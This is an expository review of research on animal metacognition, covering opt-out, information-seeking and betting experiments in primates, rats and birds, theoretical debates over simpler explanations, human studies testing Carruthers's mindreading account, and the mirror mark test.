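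On easy trials, all seven birds usually found the food when they chose a red cup. Three of them, Dolcinea, Jaylo and Poe, lifted the blue cup on 71% to 75% of hard trials, compared with 7% to 38% of easy ones. When these three did choose a red cup on a hard trial, they were right at least 80% of the time. The other four lifted the blue cup on 14% to 43% of hard trials, and when they chose a red cup on those trials, none did statistically significantly better than chance.

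Loconsole and colleagues argue that if the three birds had merely avoided long shuffles, they would have been no better than chance on the hard trials they attempted. But a jay that was good at following the cups would have been accurate on those trials whatever its reason for lifting the blue cup on the others. To test whether the birds were merely avoiding long shuffles, the researchers would have needed hard trials with no blue cup, like those on which Hampton's monkeys had to take the test. The accuracy figures also come from only about a dozen hard trials per bird. The study gives some evidence that jays monitor their uncertainty, but much less than Hampton's experiment gives for monkeys.

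### Looking again

Opt-out experiments usually involve long training, during which an animal can learn tricks. Tests in which it can look for missing information need much less training. In early research, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff let a chimpanzee called Sarah peek into one of two containers before choosing between them. She tended to peek when she did not know which held the better reward.

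Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter developed the standard version in 2001. An experimenter put food into one of several opaque tubes, in view of the animal or behind a screen. The animal could pick only one tube, but it could first bend down and look through them. Chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food went, and later studies found the same in gorillas and bonobos.

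Further experiments showed that the apes' looking was flexible. They looked less when the experimenter shook a tube and they heard the food rattle, so they were not simply searching until they saw food. When looking took more effort, they made fewer unnecessary looks but still looked when they had to. They were less good at reasoning by elimination. After finding two of three tubes empty, they rarely picked the third without checking it.

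Chimpanzees and orangutans also look for things other than food. In an experiment by Manuel Bohn and colleagues, the apes needed a tool to reach some food and could peek over a barrier to see which tools were available. They peeked more when they had not already seen the tools.

Rhesus monkeys pass the tube test too, even without training. *Scientific American*'s *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too* describes a test of semi-wild monkeys, each of which took part only once. Two tubes met in a V with a gap at the point, where a monkey could look into both tubes at once. When a screen had hidden which tube the food went into, 27 of 30 monkeys looked into the gap first, compared with only 13 when they had seen the food go in. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don't Know Something?* reports that when the researchers used a single tube with no opening in the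 middle, monkeys rarely approached the middle, even if they did not know which side held the food. They therefore went to the gap to find the food, not because they liked the centre.

#### Chimpanzees that name what they have seen

Researchers can give language-trained apes a different version of the test. Chimpanzees cannot learn to speak, partly because of their anatomy. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes how researchers instead used American Sign Language, plastic tokens and lexigrams, abstract symbols that each stand for a word. Sherman, Lana and Panzee, three chimpanzees at Georgia State University's Language Research Center, grew up using such symbols.

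In 2013, Michael Beran and colleagues reported that language-trained chimpanzees checked a closed container before naming the food in it if they had not seen the food go in. In the tube test, an ape looks for a reward it is about to grab, but these chimpanzees looked for the information they needed to give an answer.

The chimpanzees used their symbols to name foods, not to express doubt or describe their own knowledge. This experiment therefore does not show that learning symbols gave them metacognition. Apes with no language training also check tubes when they lack information, so symbols do not seem necessary for this kind of monitoring.

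#### Capuchins that look but do not use what they see

Capuchins are inconsistent in these tests. In some experiments they looked into transparent tubes whose contents they could already see, and into bent tubes where looking could not help. When looking became harder, they looked less often whether or not they needed the information, whereas apes and macaques mainly cut back on unnecessary looks.

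Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, tested whether capuchins know which piece of information they are missing. Nine monkeys chose between three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup held food in both compartments and the others in only one. The monkeys could stand up to see into the top or crouch to see into the bottom through a transparent stand. Sometimes they saw only the top or only the bottom being filled, so a monkey that knew what it was missing should have looked in the compartments it had not seen being filled.

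The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they did not match the kind of peek to the missing information. Many had started peeking before all the cups were full, so the researchers repeated the test with the table too far away for peeking to reveal anything until the cups were filled. The monkeys still did not match their peeks to the missing information. Peeking in the right place did not lead to significantly better choices either. In the repeat test, the monkeys chose the best cup on 52% of trials when they had peeked appropriately and on 46% when they had not.

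In a further experiment, sixteen capuchins had to find the one cup among four that contained food and had no lid. They again peeked more when they could not see the cups, which suggests that they were not just foraging, since they needed to know about lids as well as food. But again they did not look in the most useful place, and peeking did not significantly improve their choices. Capuchins seem to be sensitive to missing information without keeping track of what is missing.

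#### Two views that conflict

Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would look again after evidence contradicted their first choice. Each chimpanzee chose between two boxes after seeing the food inside them through windows. The experimenters then turned the boxes to reveal a second set of windows, with lenses that could make the larger reward look smaller and the smaller one larger. When the two views conflicted, chimpanzees tended to peek in from the top before making their final choice. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

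In a second experiment, the conflict came from a partner of the same species, who had seen into the boxes and pointed to one of them. Children of both ages looked again if the partner disagreed with their choice, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. The researchers suggest that people are unusual in solving such problems socially. The result fits the view of Heyes and colleagues that people learn explicit metacognition from one another. It might also reflect something narrower, such as chimpanzees' lack of interest in being helped by pointing.

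### Betting on an answer

Researchers can use bets to test an animal's confidence after it has answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an Arctic fox, describes an experiment in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, one at a time. The monkeys then saw nine pictures and touched the one they thought had been among the six. Before learning whether they were right, they chose a high-confidence or a low-confidence symbol. High confidence earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. Low confidence earned a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

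The rewards were tokens on the screen, which the monkeys exchanged for food once they had collected enough. They had first learned to bet on perceptual judgements. According to Hampton, they carried the skill over to the memory test, so they had not merely learned how to bet on particular pictures. In a later version, monkeys also placed sensible bets before taking the test, and they lost tokens they had already earned if they bet wrongly. Some experiments of this kind have failed. In one, monkeys remembered certain pictures less well than others, but most bet much the same on both.

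Chimpanzees can show confidence in an answer by walking to where the reward will appear. Beran and colleagues gave chimpanzees a matching problem on a computer, but the food for a right answer appeared somewhere else. If the animal was not there in time, it lost the reward. The chimpanzees were more likely to set off before receiving any feedback when they had answered correctly. Capuchins did something similar, but less precisely, in a version with the computer and the food in separate rooms.

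Birds have had more success with bets than with declining tests in advance. According to Loconsole and colleagues, large-billed crows and some pigeons and bantams could judge an answer they had just given, but birds failed when they had to predict whether they would succeed. An animal that has just answered can use how the attempt went, including how long it took, but one that decides beforehand has to rely on something else, such as its memory.

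### Changing a choice when the evidence changes

A chimpanzee that declines a test is responding to how much it knows, but to change its mind it may also have to compare its reasons. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues studied this by giving chimpanzees conflicting evidence about which container held a reward (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, *Science*, 2025). The animals lived in a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda (404 Media, *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). Weak evidence might be the sound of food rattling in a shaken box, and strong evidence a direct view of the food.

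The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the evidence for the alternative was weaker, and switched when it was stronger. This matches a formal model of how a rational thinker would revise a belief. Always following the latest clue or always sticking to the first choice would not have produced this pattern.

In the fifth and most complicated experiment, the researchers undermined a reason the chimpanzees already had. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that the chimpanzees changed their minds when a reason was "defeated", and took this as evidence that they were aware of why they held a belief. The paper concludes that they represent and weigh evidence explicitly, as part of a reflective process.

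This directly challenges Bermúdez, who holds that a creature without language cannot consider whether evidence supports a conclusion. He could reply that the chimpanzees only thought about boxes and sounds. A chimpanzee that learns that a rattle does not come from food may stop expecting food in that box without thinking about its earlier belief. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the chimpanzees simply followed the latest clue, but it is less clear that they had to think about their beliefs to succeed. Unlike the other designs, it also gave them no separate way to show how confident they were.

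### Which species succeed, and what they may have inherited

The results are most convincing when a species succeeds in several designs, since a shortcut that works in one may not work in another. The table includes only the three main designs. A dash means the studies described here give no result.

| Species | Declining a test | Looking again | Betting or acting on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
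| Rhesus monkeys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzees | – | Yes | Yes |
| Orangutans and gorillas | Yes, but only one animal in each experiment when deciding in advance | Yes | – |
| Bonobos, Japanese and lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons | – | Yes | – |
| Capuchins | Seldom | Partly | Partly |
| Lemurs (three species) | – | No | – |
| Rats | Some rats | Yes | – |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Yes, in one animal | – | – |
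| Eurasian jays | Three of seven | – | – |
| Western scrub-jays | – | Yes | – |
| Large-billed crows | No | – | Yes |
| Pigeons | Mostly no | – | Some birds |

Rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas therefore meet Hampton's criteria in more than one design. Rats do too, if we accept their mixed opt-out results and *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, in which rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information from there. Several other species have passed only one kind of test, often because researchers have tried only one. Capuchins have had partial successes in all three kinds of test, and lemurs are the only primates in the table with no successes.

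The consistent results in apes, macaques and baboons suggest that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor that humans share, which lived roughly 25 to 30 million years ago. If so, some ability to monitor one's own knowledge existed in our lineage long before anyone spoke, and it cannot have needed language to arise. This conclusion applies only to the monitoring that these tests measure, since none of them requires an animal to use concepts of belief or doubt to judge its own state of mind.

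Different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, so it does not guarantee a shared inheritance. Researchers have tested apes mainly by letting them look for food, with little training, whereas macaques have often had long training on computers. Subias and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why individual apes vary more than macaques do. Rhesus monkeys have also passed the tube test, so the comparison does not depend entirely on different methods.

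When the ability evolved is less clear. Capuchins' ancestors separated from those of apes and macaques about 40 million years ago, so the capuchins' uneven results could mean that the more flexible form evolved after that. But capuchins also take risks readily, which makes declining a test less attractive to them, and they do better when there are fewer places to search. The results in rats suggest a much older origin. If rats and monkeys inherited the same ability, their common ancestor had it some 90 million years ago, and capuchins and lemurs must either have lost part of it or been given tests that suited them badly. If rats evolved it separately, neither explanation is needed for the weaker results in capuchins and lemurs.

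Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Pigeons have done poorly on these tests and some members of the crow family fairly well, so the crow family more likely evolved metacognition separately than inherited it from that ancestor. A jay that hides food would benefit from knowing how well it remembers a hiding place. But some pigeons and bantams have placed accurate bets, and too few birds of each species have been tested to show which species lack the ability.

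Failures are especially hard to interpret. The only study of lemurs used transparent tubes as a comparison, and the lemurs may not have understood that they could see through them. Looking inside also took so little effort that they had no reason to look only when they needed to. Subias and colleagues suggest testing lemurs with smells or sounds, which matter more in their daily lives.

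## Whether simpler explanations account for the animal results

A monkey that declines a test when its memory is poor behaves as if it knew that its memory was poor, but it might decline for reasons that don't require it to know anything about its own mind. Researchers on animal metacognition have therefore spent much of their effort looking for simpler explanations and designing experiments that could rule them out.

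### Morgan's Canon

In the 1890s the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" psychological process if a "lower" one would explain it adequately. His terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate. Morgan had watched Tony's many earlier attempts and concluded that trial and error was enough to explain the skill, though a visitor might have thought the dog understood how the gate worked.

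Researchers still use this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, to decide who has the burden of proof. Crystal and Foote apply it in *Metacognition in Animals*, placing that burden on anyone who credits an animal with metacognition. They argue that if a model in which the animal represents only the outside world reproduces the data, researchers should not choose a metacognitive explanation without separate evidence that the model cannot explain.

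Morgan's canon is hard to apply because psychologists have no agreed scale for ranking processes as higher or lower. An explanation that uses only lower processes can also be complicated, for example if it needs a different learned habit for every experiment. Macaques and people behave almost identically in some of these tasks, so if people decline a trial because they feel unsure, a different explanation for macaques needs its own justification. Morgan later allowed complex interpretations for species that had shown independent signs of high intelligence. The canon is a sensible guide to which explanation to test first, but it cannot establish that an animal lacks the higher process.

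### Habits and competing responses

An animal might avoid hard stimuli because they have led to errors before, as a rat avoids a food that once made it ill. Smith, Redford and colleagues tested this by delaying feedback in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, and one of their two monkeys still declined trials adaptively. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues also delayed feedback, and moved monkeys and people through a series of quite different tasks. Habits formed around one task's stimuli would help little in the next, yet the monkeys continued to decline trials adaptively.

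Crystal and Foote defend a subtler model, which David Smith's own group had worked out in 2008. Suppose a rat has to classify a noise as short or long. The pull towards answering "short" is strongest for the shortest noises and fades as they get longer, and the pull towards "long" does the reverse. If declining to answer has earned food in the past, the rat also feels a weak pull towards declining, which is the same for every noise. It does whatever pulls hardest. Near the middle of the range, both answers pull so weakly that the rat declines.

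This model also explains why animals are more accurate on tests they choose than on tests they have to take. The same noise seems slightly longer on some trials than on others. The rat declines the test when the noise seems middling, so it takes the test when the noise seems clearly short or long. Crystal and Foote apply the model to Hampton's monkeys by replacing the length of the noise with the strength of a memory. The memory fades as the delay grows, until the certain reward is more attractive than the test.

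One weakness of the habit-based model is its assumption that past rewards make declining attractive. In several experiments, declining earned monkeys nothing except the next trial, and they still used it well. A good fit also doesn't single out one explanation. Researchers fitted two models with the same number of adjustable parameters to about 3,000 trials by one macaque. The habit-based model's predictions of his response rates were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a model in which he set two boundaries around an uncertain region. But those boundaries lay on a scale of how dense the screen looked, so even the supposedly metacognitive model could describe an animal that was thinking only about the screen.

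Another simple explanation is response competition. If the test and the option to decline appear together, an animal that doesn't know the right answer is only weakly drawn to any of the answers, so it declines. Hampton avoided this problem by making his monkeys choose before the test appeared, and having animals bet after they answer avoids it too. In the tube task, response competition predicts that animals will grab sooner and look less when the reward is better. Subias and colleagues report that apes and macaques did not do this. Apes looked more often for a better reward, even when they had seen where it went, though they may have just enjoyed looking at it.

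### Carruthers on risk and curiosity

Carruthers agrees that the monkeys are not just following habits. Carruthers and Williams think monkeys make decisions as people often do, by imagining the actions open to them and responding emotionally to the likely results. A monkey facing a difficult screen imagines answering "sparse" or "dense", expects a boring time-out and prefers the option that avoids it. Its feelings are about the actions and their results, so it can decline to answer without representing its own uncertainty.

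People who do these tasks usually say they declined because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams think this is weak evidence that awareness of uncertainty guided them. People are poor at identifying which of their mental states caused an action, and uncertainty may affect a choice whether or not the person notices it. Carruthers imagines someone who says they took the test whenever they could recall the picture. Although this person mentions recalling, they may have followed a rule about the screen, which was to take the test if that picture was on it and otherwise decline.

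This account led to a successful prediction about capuchins, which had seldom declined hard trials. In 2012 Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins were just less sensitive to risk than macaques, which implied that they would decline more often if guessing were riskier. With two possible answers, a guess succeeds half the time. When experimenters later offered six, so that a guess would succeed less than a fifth of the time, capuchins began to decline adaptively, though still not very often. The result fits Carruthers's account well, but capuchins that monitor their uncertainty and usually prefer to gamble would behave the same way.

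Carruthers attributes searching to curiosity, which he regards as an attitude towards a question about the world, such as "Where is the food?" On his account, an ape that finds no answer in memory becomes curious and looks until it has one, without thinking about its own ignorance. In support, Carruthers and Williams cite experiments in which monkeys and pigeons gave up part of a reward to learn a few seconds early whether food was coming, although this information did not affect whether it came. The animals valued the information for itself, so hunger alone cannot explain their behaviour, but we need not suppose that they had a concept of knowledge.

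Jordan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which an animal must look in the particular place that holds the missing information. Their capuchins failed, but even success would not refute Carruthers, since an animal that wonders what is in the bottom of a cup has a reason to look there and nowhere else.

### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

A simple example shows why it is so hard to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a screen is sparse or dense. A correct answer earns 1 unit of reward, an error costs 1, and opting out earns 0.2. If the monkey's chance of being right is *p*, the average value of answering is

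*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1.

This is greater than 0.2 only if *p* is greater than 0.6, so the monkey should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 0.6.

The monkey could apply this rule by thinking only about the screen. It estimates the probability, *q*, that the screen is dense. Answering "dense" succeeds with probability *q*, and answering "sparse" succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. The monkey should therefore decline when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6, because both answers then have less than a 0.6 probability of success.

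Alternatively, the monkey could make a judgement and then estimate the probability that the judgement is right. But the judgement "dense" is right exactly when the screen is dense, so this probability is also *q*. If the monkey judges the screen sparse, the probability is 1 − *q*.

| Probability that the screen is dense | Better answer | Probability that this judgement is right | Average value of answering | Best choice |
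|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Dense | 0.90 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 0.55 | Dense | 0.55 | 0.10 | Opt out |
| 0.42 | Sparse | 0.58 | 0.16 | Opt out |
| 0.30 | Sparse | 0.70 | 0.40 | Answer |

The two methods lead to the same choice on every trial, so we can't work out which one a monkey used from the trials it declined. The same holds for memory, if we replace "the screen is dense" with "this picture was on the screen earlier", and for bets, with different payoffs. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* similarly argues that confidence ratings are, computationally, estimates of uncertainty in the signals behind a decision, and that even a simple artificial neural network can produce them.

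Hampton's results are harder to explain with a first-order account, because his monkeys had to decide whether to take the memory test before they saw it. Carruthers and Williams reply that a monkey needs only to have a memory of the picture, not to monitor that memory. If an image of the picture comes to mind, the test looks promising, and otherwise the guaranteed reward looks better. They argue that having a memory just means acting differently than one would without it.

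This reply overlooks a difference between two uses of memory. A memory of a picture of a boat ordinarily helps a monkey choose the boat. In Hampton's experiment the monkey also had to choose between taking the test and declining it. The right choice was the same whether it remembered a boat or a flower, so its choice depended on whether it had a memory, not on what the memory was about. Many researchers mean something close to this by monitoring, although the monkey could respond to this difference without thinking of it as a fact about its memory.

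### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

The two estimates in the example are equal only because they use the same evidence. If experimenters can change an animal's confidence without changing its accuracy, confidence must depend on something besides the evidence for the answer.

Magnetic stimulation lets researchers disturb an animal's memory directly. *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* describes a rhesus monkey that did a memory task in which each picture first reached only one half of the brain. When magnetic pulses disrupted that half, he remembered less accurately and used the "uncertain" response more often than under control conditions. He was therefore responding to his internal state, not to how difficult the pictures looked. But his accuracy and confidence fell together, as they would if he had no memory to act on.

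Interfering with monkeys' frontal cortex has impaired their judgments of their own answers without impairing the answers. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which Miyamoto and others temporarily inactivated regions of the frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at judging whether their answers were right. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports similar work with two monkeys, each of which did more than 2,300 trials of a perceptual task. They received a magnetic pulse or a sham pulse over one area of the prefrontal cortex, 100 milliseconds after either the stimulus appeared or they had decided. The stimulation made their wagers on their answers less reliable but did not make the answers less accurate, and its effect depended on the timing.

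That experiment also tested whether the monkeys were judging their confidence by their own behaviour. Slow answers are often wrong, so a monkey could bet cautiously whenever it had been slow. According to Subias and colleagues, the monkeys relied on their reaction times only when stimulation had disrupted the prefrontal cortex, so they seem to have normally had a better source of information.

Smith's group used a different kind of interference, giving monkeys a second task to do at the same time. The extra mental load disrupted the monkeys' use of the uncertain response but not their accuracy on the main task.

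Confidence can also be misplaced. The University of Rochester's *Monkey sees. . . monkey knows?* describes monkeys that were more confident of remembering high-contrast images, even though contrast did not affect how well they remembered them. People have similar illusions. They expect to remember words in large print better, but the size makes little difference.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a monkey's confidence is only the strength of its evidence. But weighing risks is also a separate process, which could fail while memory and perception work normally. Carruthers thinks a monkey has to hold the possible actions in mind to compare them, which would explain why a second task gets in the way. The effect of contrast illusions could have an emotional explanation. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, point out that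 things we process easily tend to feel good, and that good feelings make people more willing to take risks. A monkey might bet high after a vivid picture because the risky option seems attractive, without judging how well it remembers.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

The psychologist Josef Perner has described the difficulty as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A lost hiker may slow down and look around at every fork before she realises she is lost. Similarly, a monkey may decline a test because it is uncertain, without knowing that it is uncertain. Subias and colleagues report that Perner considers this the biggest obstacle to detecting metacognition through behaviour.

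The frontal experiments suggest a possibility between the two. When stimulation impairs a monkey's bets but not its answers, the monkey still has the information it needs to answer but has lost some signal about how good that information is. The hiker's brain might likewise have a signal that makes her uneasy when her route stops matching her memory, before she thinks about being lost.

Proust argues that such a signal is enough for metacognition, even if it does not represent what a memory or perception is about. On her account, the signal depends on cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. An animal learns from experience which cues predict success, much as it learns which places have food, except that some of the feedback comes from its own activity. These cues produce the feelings of confidence or doubt that guide procedural metacognition.

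Proust supports this with an experiment in which rats identified the stronger smell in a mixture, then could either wait several seconds for a reward or give up and start again. Even with the same mixture, they were more willing to wait after right answers than after wrong ones, so they had not merely learned how often each mixture led to a reward. In about a fifth of the cells recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, activity predicted whether the choice was right, and it followed accuracy rather than expected reward. Carruthers could reply that a mixture smells slightly different each time, and that the cells may reflect how clear the smell was on that trial.

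Proust also describes monkeys that collected tokens by judging whether screens were sparse or dense. If they made an error, they lost all the tokens they had saved. Before answering, they could cash in their savings, but this caused an unpleasant delay, and they still had to answer. The monkeys often cashed in when they were unsure. Proust takes this as evidence that they combined their uncertainty with the amount at stake, but we would also expect it from an animal that weighs risks. The rat results are better evidence for her view, because the rats' brain activity tracked success separately from reward.

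However, finding a confidence signal in the brain does not show that the animal uses it. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* reports that a simple weighted average of activity in monkeys' parietal cortex estimated their confidence, even though nobody had trained them to report it. According to the paper, the monkeys might not use this information. The inactivation experiments are more persuasive because they changed what the monkeys did.

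Proust also answers Carruthers's complaint that broad definitions make almost any control process metacognitive. She says that metacognition has to involve control by the whole animal over a cognitive activity, such as remembering or looking for information. The brain's automatic combining of sight and touch doesn't qualify, because it produces no feeling that the animal can follow or ignore. Judging whether one can jump a stream doesn't qualify either, because the question is about physical ability, not about whether one knows enough. This is a good answer, but it relies on animals having feelings of confidence that they can choose to act on, which behaviour and brain recordings support only indirectly.

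The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, as Proust says. Carruthers accepts that animals have emotions such as curiosity and uncertainty, which direct their attention and search. The factual question is whether these emotions track how well the animal is remembering or perceiving, or only what it stands to gain or lose. Proust also asks how a gap in information could cause curiosity unless something in the animal registers the size of the gap. If Carruthers proposed a mechanism that compares the information the animal has with what it needs, his theory would be very similar to hers.

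### Self-knowledge as mindreading

Carruthers's doubts about monkeys are part of a larger theory, set out in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people know their own beliefs and decisions by using the same ability they use to interpret other people's minds. They have more evidence in their own case, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but they still have to interpret it. Someone who catches herself thinking "Not him again" may conclude that she dislikes a visitor she had thought she liked.

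Carruthers and Williams give an evolutionary reason for this view. If monkeys could already monitor their own minds at least 25 million years ago, humans should be excellent at it, since we depend on learning and reasoning more than any other species. Yet people's judgements about their own thinking are only weakly accurate. The ability to make these judgements develops late, varies between cultures and improves with teaching, whereas the ability to read other minds seems to develop early in all cultures. This argument is reasonable for declarative metacognition but less convincing for procedural metacognition, which might be good enough for most purposes and so face little pressure to improve.

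#### Testing the theory in people

In a comment on the monkey experiments, Carruthers predicted that autistic people, who often find mindreading difficult, would judge their own uncertainty less accurately but still opt out sensibly. Nicholson and colleagues have since tested this in two studies.

In the 2020 study, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic young people judged which of two patches had more pixels or was a lighter blue. In the implicit task, modelled on monkeys' bets, they then clicked one of two shapes. One shape won 30 points after a right answer and lost 30 after a wrong one, while the other won or lost 10. The explicit task had the same payoffs, but participants answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?" instead of choosing a shape.

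The researchers measured how well these choices distinguished right answers from wrong ones, allowing for how well each person judged the patches. The autistic group did worse than the others on the explicit task but not on the implicit one. Across all participants, performance on one task did not predict performance on the other (the correlation was −0.001). In an earlier study by the same researchers, adults could opt out of hard trials, and the correlation between how well they opted out and how well they judged their confidence was also close to zero.

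Another experiment tested 160 students, each of whom did one of the tasks, either by itself or while listening to short phrases and naming the speaker's emotion. The extra mindreading made explicit confidence judgements less accurate but had no significant effect on bets. Confidence judgements were not significantly less accurate when other volunteers identified whether the speaker was male or female.

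The results match Carruthers's prediction and suggest that people can bet well without the resources they use to describe their own minds. But the lack of correlation between the two tasks is weak evidence. Nicholson and colleagues admit that their samples were too small to detect even the modest correlations they expected between confidence and mindreading. Each person also did only 60 trials per task, and with so few trials, random error makes any real correlation look smaller. The two tasks were so alike that we might expect performance on them to correlate for reasons unrelated to metacognition, such as how carefully people were paying attention, so finding no correlation at all may mean that the measurements were noisy.

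The effect of the second task is better evidence, although naming emotions may simply be harder than identifying a speaker's sex. Nicholson and colleagues also accept that people might have separate metacognitive abilities, some guiding bets and others guiding verbal judgements, which is roughly Proust's view. The study therefore counts against using a monkey's bets as evidence of declarative metacognition, but it leaves open whether procedural metacognition is a form of metacognition.

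#### The charge of a double standard

Smith and his colleagues replied to Carruthers in *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009). They accuse Carruthers of applying a stricter standard of evidence to metacognition than to mindreading, because he looked for simpler explanations whenever an animal seemed to monitor its own mind but accepted experiments that seemed to show animals reading the minds of others. Yet a chimpanzee that avoids food a rival can see might also be following a simple rule about where the rival is facing.

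The charge is fair about mindreading in animals, but Carruthers does not apply one standard to animals and another to people, since he thinks people also do these tasks without representing their uncertainty. *Submetacognition*, a proposal for a 2026 conference paper, is more consistently sceptical. It starts from Cecilia Heyes's suggestion that animals may respond to one another's behaviour without representing one another's minds, and argues that humans and other animals may similarly guide themselves by tracking their own behaviour. For example, three chimpanzees moved their hands back and forth between answers more often on harder problems, and an animal could treat such wavering as a sign that it should look again. Such outward cues may explain some successes, but the prefrontal experiment with Uranus and Neptune suggests that macaques do not usually need them.

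Couchman and colleagues also ask how mindreading could have come before any knowledge of one's own mind. A child who sees Johnny reaching for the biscuit jar may learn from his mother that Johnny wants a biscuit, and later apply the idea to himself. But the first animal to read minds had nobody to teach it, and Couchman and colleagues doubt that it could have attributed wants to others without first understanding its own. Carruthers could answer that natural selection may have given animals a basic concept of wanting because it helped them predict what others would do. An animal can have wants and act on them before it has any thoughts about them.

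If Carruthers is right, people differ in kind from monkeys because they can know their own minds, but language did not produce that difference. Language could still make self-knowledge much richer, since inner speech gives people a lot to interpret. How much people differ from other animals in self-knowledge would also depend on how much they differ in mindreading. If chimpanzees understand what others want or can see, they might be able to apply the same concepts to themselves, which would give them a limited form of declarative metacognition.

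### What the experiments can decide

Experiments have largely ruled out learned avoidance of particular stimuli as a general explanation for macaques' choices. Response competition cannot explain their success when they choose whether to take a test before it begins, or bet on their answer afterwards. Brain inactivation studies also make it likely that macaques have a confidence signal partly separate from the memory or perception it concerns. Researchers have much less evidence of this kind for other species, so a simple habit could still explain some of the results in animals such as rats or jays.

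Experiments on animals cannot easily show whether this signal represents the animal's own state of mind or the risk of acting. Carruthers and Williams suggest an indirect test in people, who would search for missing information while judging how confident they were about something else. If searching is metacognitive, the confidence judgements should interfere with it more than an equally difficult task without such judgements. If they don't, that would support Carruthers, but the result might not apply to monkeys, which could solve the same problem differently.

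Who is right about this matters less for the question of language. A macaque's doubt works without words, whether we call it metacognition or a sense of risk. Neither Proust nor Carruthers thinks that declining a test shows that a monkey can judge, "I believe this but may be wrong." Someone who holds that only this kind of judgement depends on language could accept every result in macaques without changing their view.

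## Mirror tests, the bodily self and personal identity

A macaque may register doubt without any idea of itself as the one who doubts. Psychologists have mostly tested for that idea with mirrors, assuming that an animal that recognises its reflection is aware of itself. Mirror tests can detect only some of the abilities that the term "self-awareness" covers.

### Bodily, social and introspective self-awareness

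The philosopher David DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, distinguishes bodily, social and introspective self-awareness, and adds narrative identity as a fourth kind.

Bodily self-awareness is the sense that one's body is one's own, to feel with and to move. A baby who grabs her foot feels something in both hand and foot, but when she grabs a block she feels it only in her hand, so she begins to learn that the foot is part of her. DeGrazia thinks that mammals, birds and reptiles have this awareness and that some insects may have it too. He is more doubtful about frogs. After surgeons rewired a frog's brain, it reversed left and right when snapping at prey but still walked around obstacles correctly, as if it had no single sense of where things were in relation to its body.

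Social self-awareness is knowing one's place in a group. Vervet monkeys, for instance, know who outranks whom and who is related to whom. Introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, such as being angry or unsure, and DeGrazia counts the monkeys that declined hard tests as evidence of it. Kaiser points out in *Taking Bodily Self-Awareness in Animals Seriously* that on DeGrazia's view both kinds depend on bodily self-awareness. An animal can't navigate a group unless it has some sense that it can act.

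DeGrazia also thinks that introspective awareness is widespread, because a memory of a past event would be useless to an animal that did not recognise it as a memory. This inference seems hasty. Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, imagines a dog that sees another dog it has met before. Thinking "this is familiar" could be enough to make it wary or playful. It would not need to think "I have seen this dog before", which is partly a thought about itself.

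### Gallup's mark test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in 1970. According to *Simian Selves*, he had noticed that most animals treated their reflection as another animal or ignored it, whereas one chimpanzee used a mirror to groom parts of his body that he could not otherwise see. Gallup then tested four wild-born chimpanzees. The child psychologist Beulah Amsterdam devised a similar test independently, as *Wild recognition* notes. The usual procedure is as follows:

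1. The animal lives with a mirror for some days. At first it usually threatens or greets its reflection.
2. It starts to make odd, repeated movements, as if checking whether the reflection moves when it does.
3. It uses the mirror to inspect parts of its body that are normally out of sight, such as the inside of its mouth.
4. While the animal is under anaesthetic, the experimenter puts a mark on its face or another place that it can see only in the mirror.
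5. After it wakes, observers check whether it touches the mark when it has a mirror and leaves it alone when it does not.

Gallup's chimpanzees reached for the red marks on their faces once they saw them in the mirror. Two marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror before did not inspect their marks during half an hour in front of one.

Some animals fail the mirror test even when others of their species pass. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) gives pass rates of about 40% for 97 chimpanzees and 30% for 15 gorillas. Three of six orangutans, one of three Asian elephants, two of five magpies and all four bottlenose dolphins passed. About 65% of human infants pass by 18 months. Monkeys, dogs, cats, pigs and parrots have generally failed. In 2020 Gallup and James Anderson accepted the evidence only for chimpanzees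 and, to a lesser degree, orangutans.

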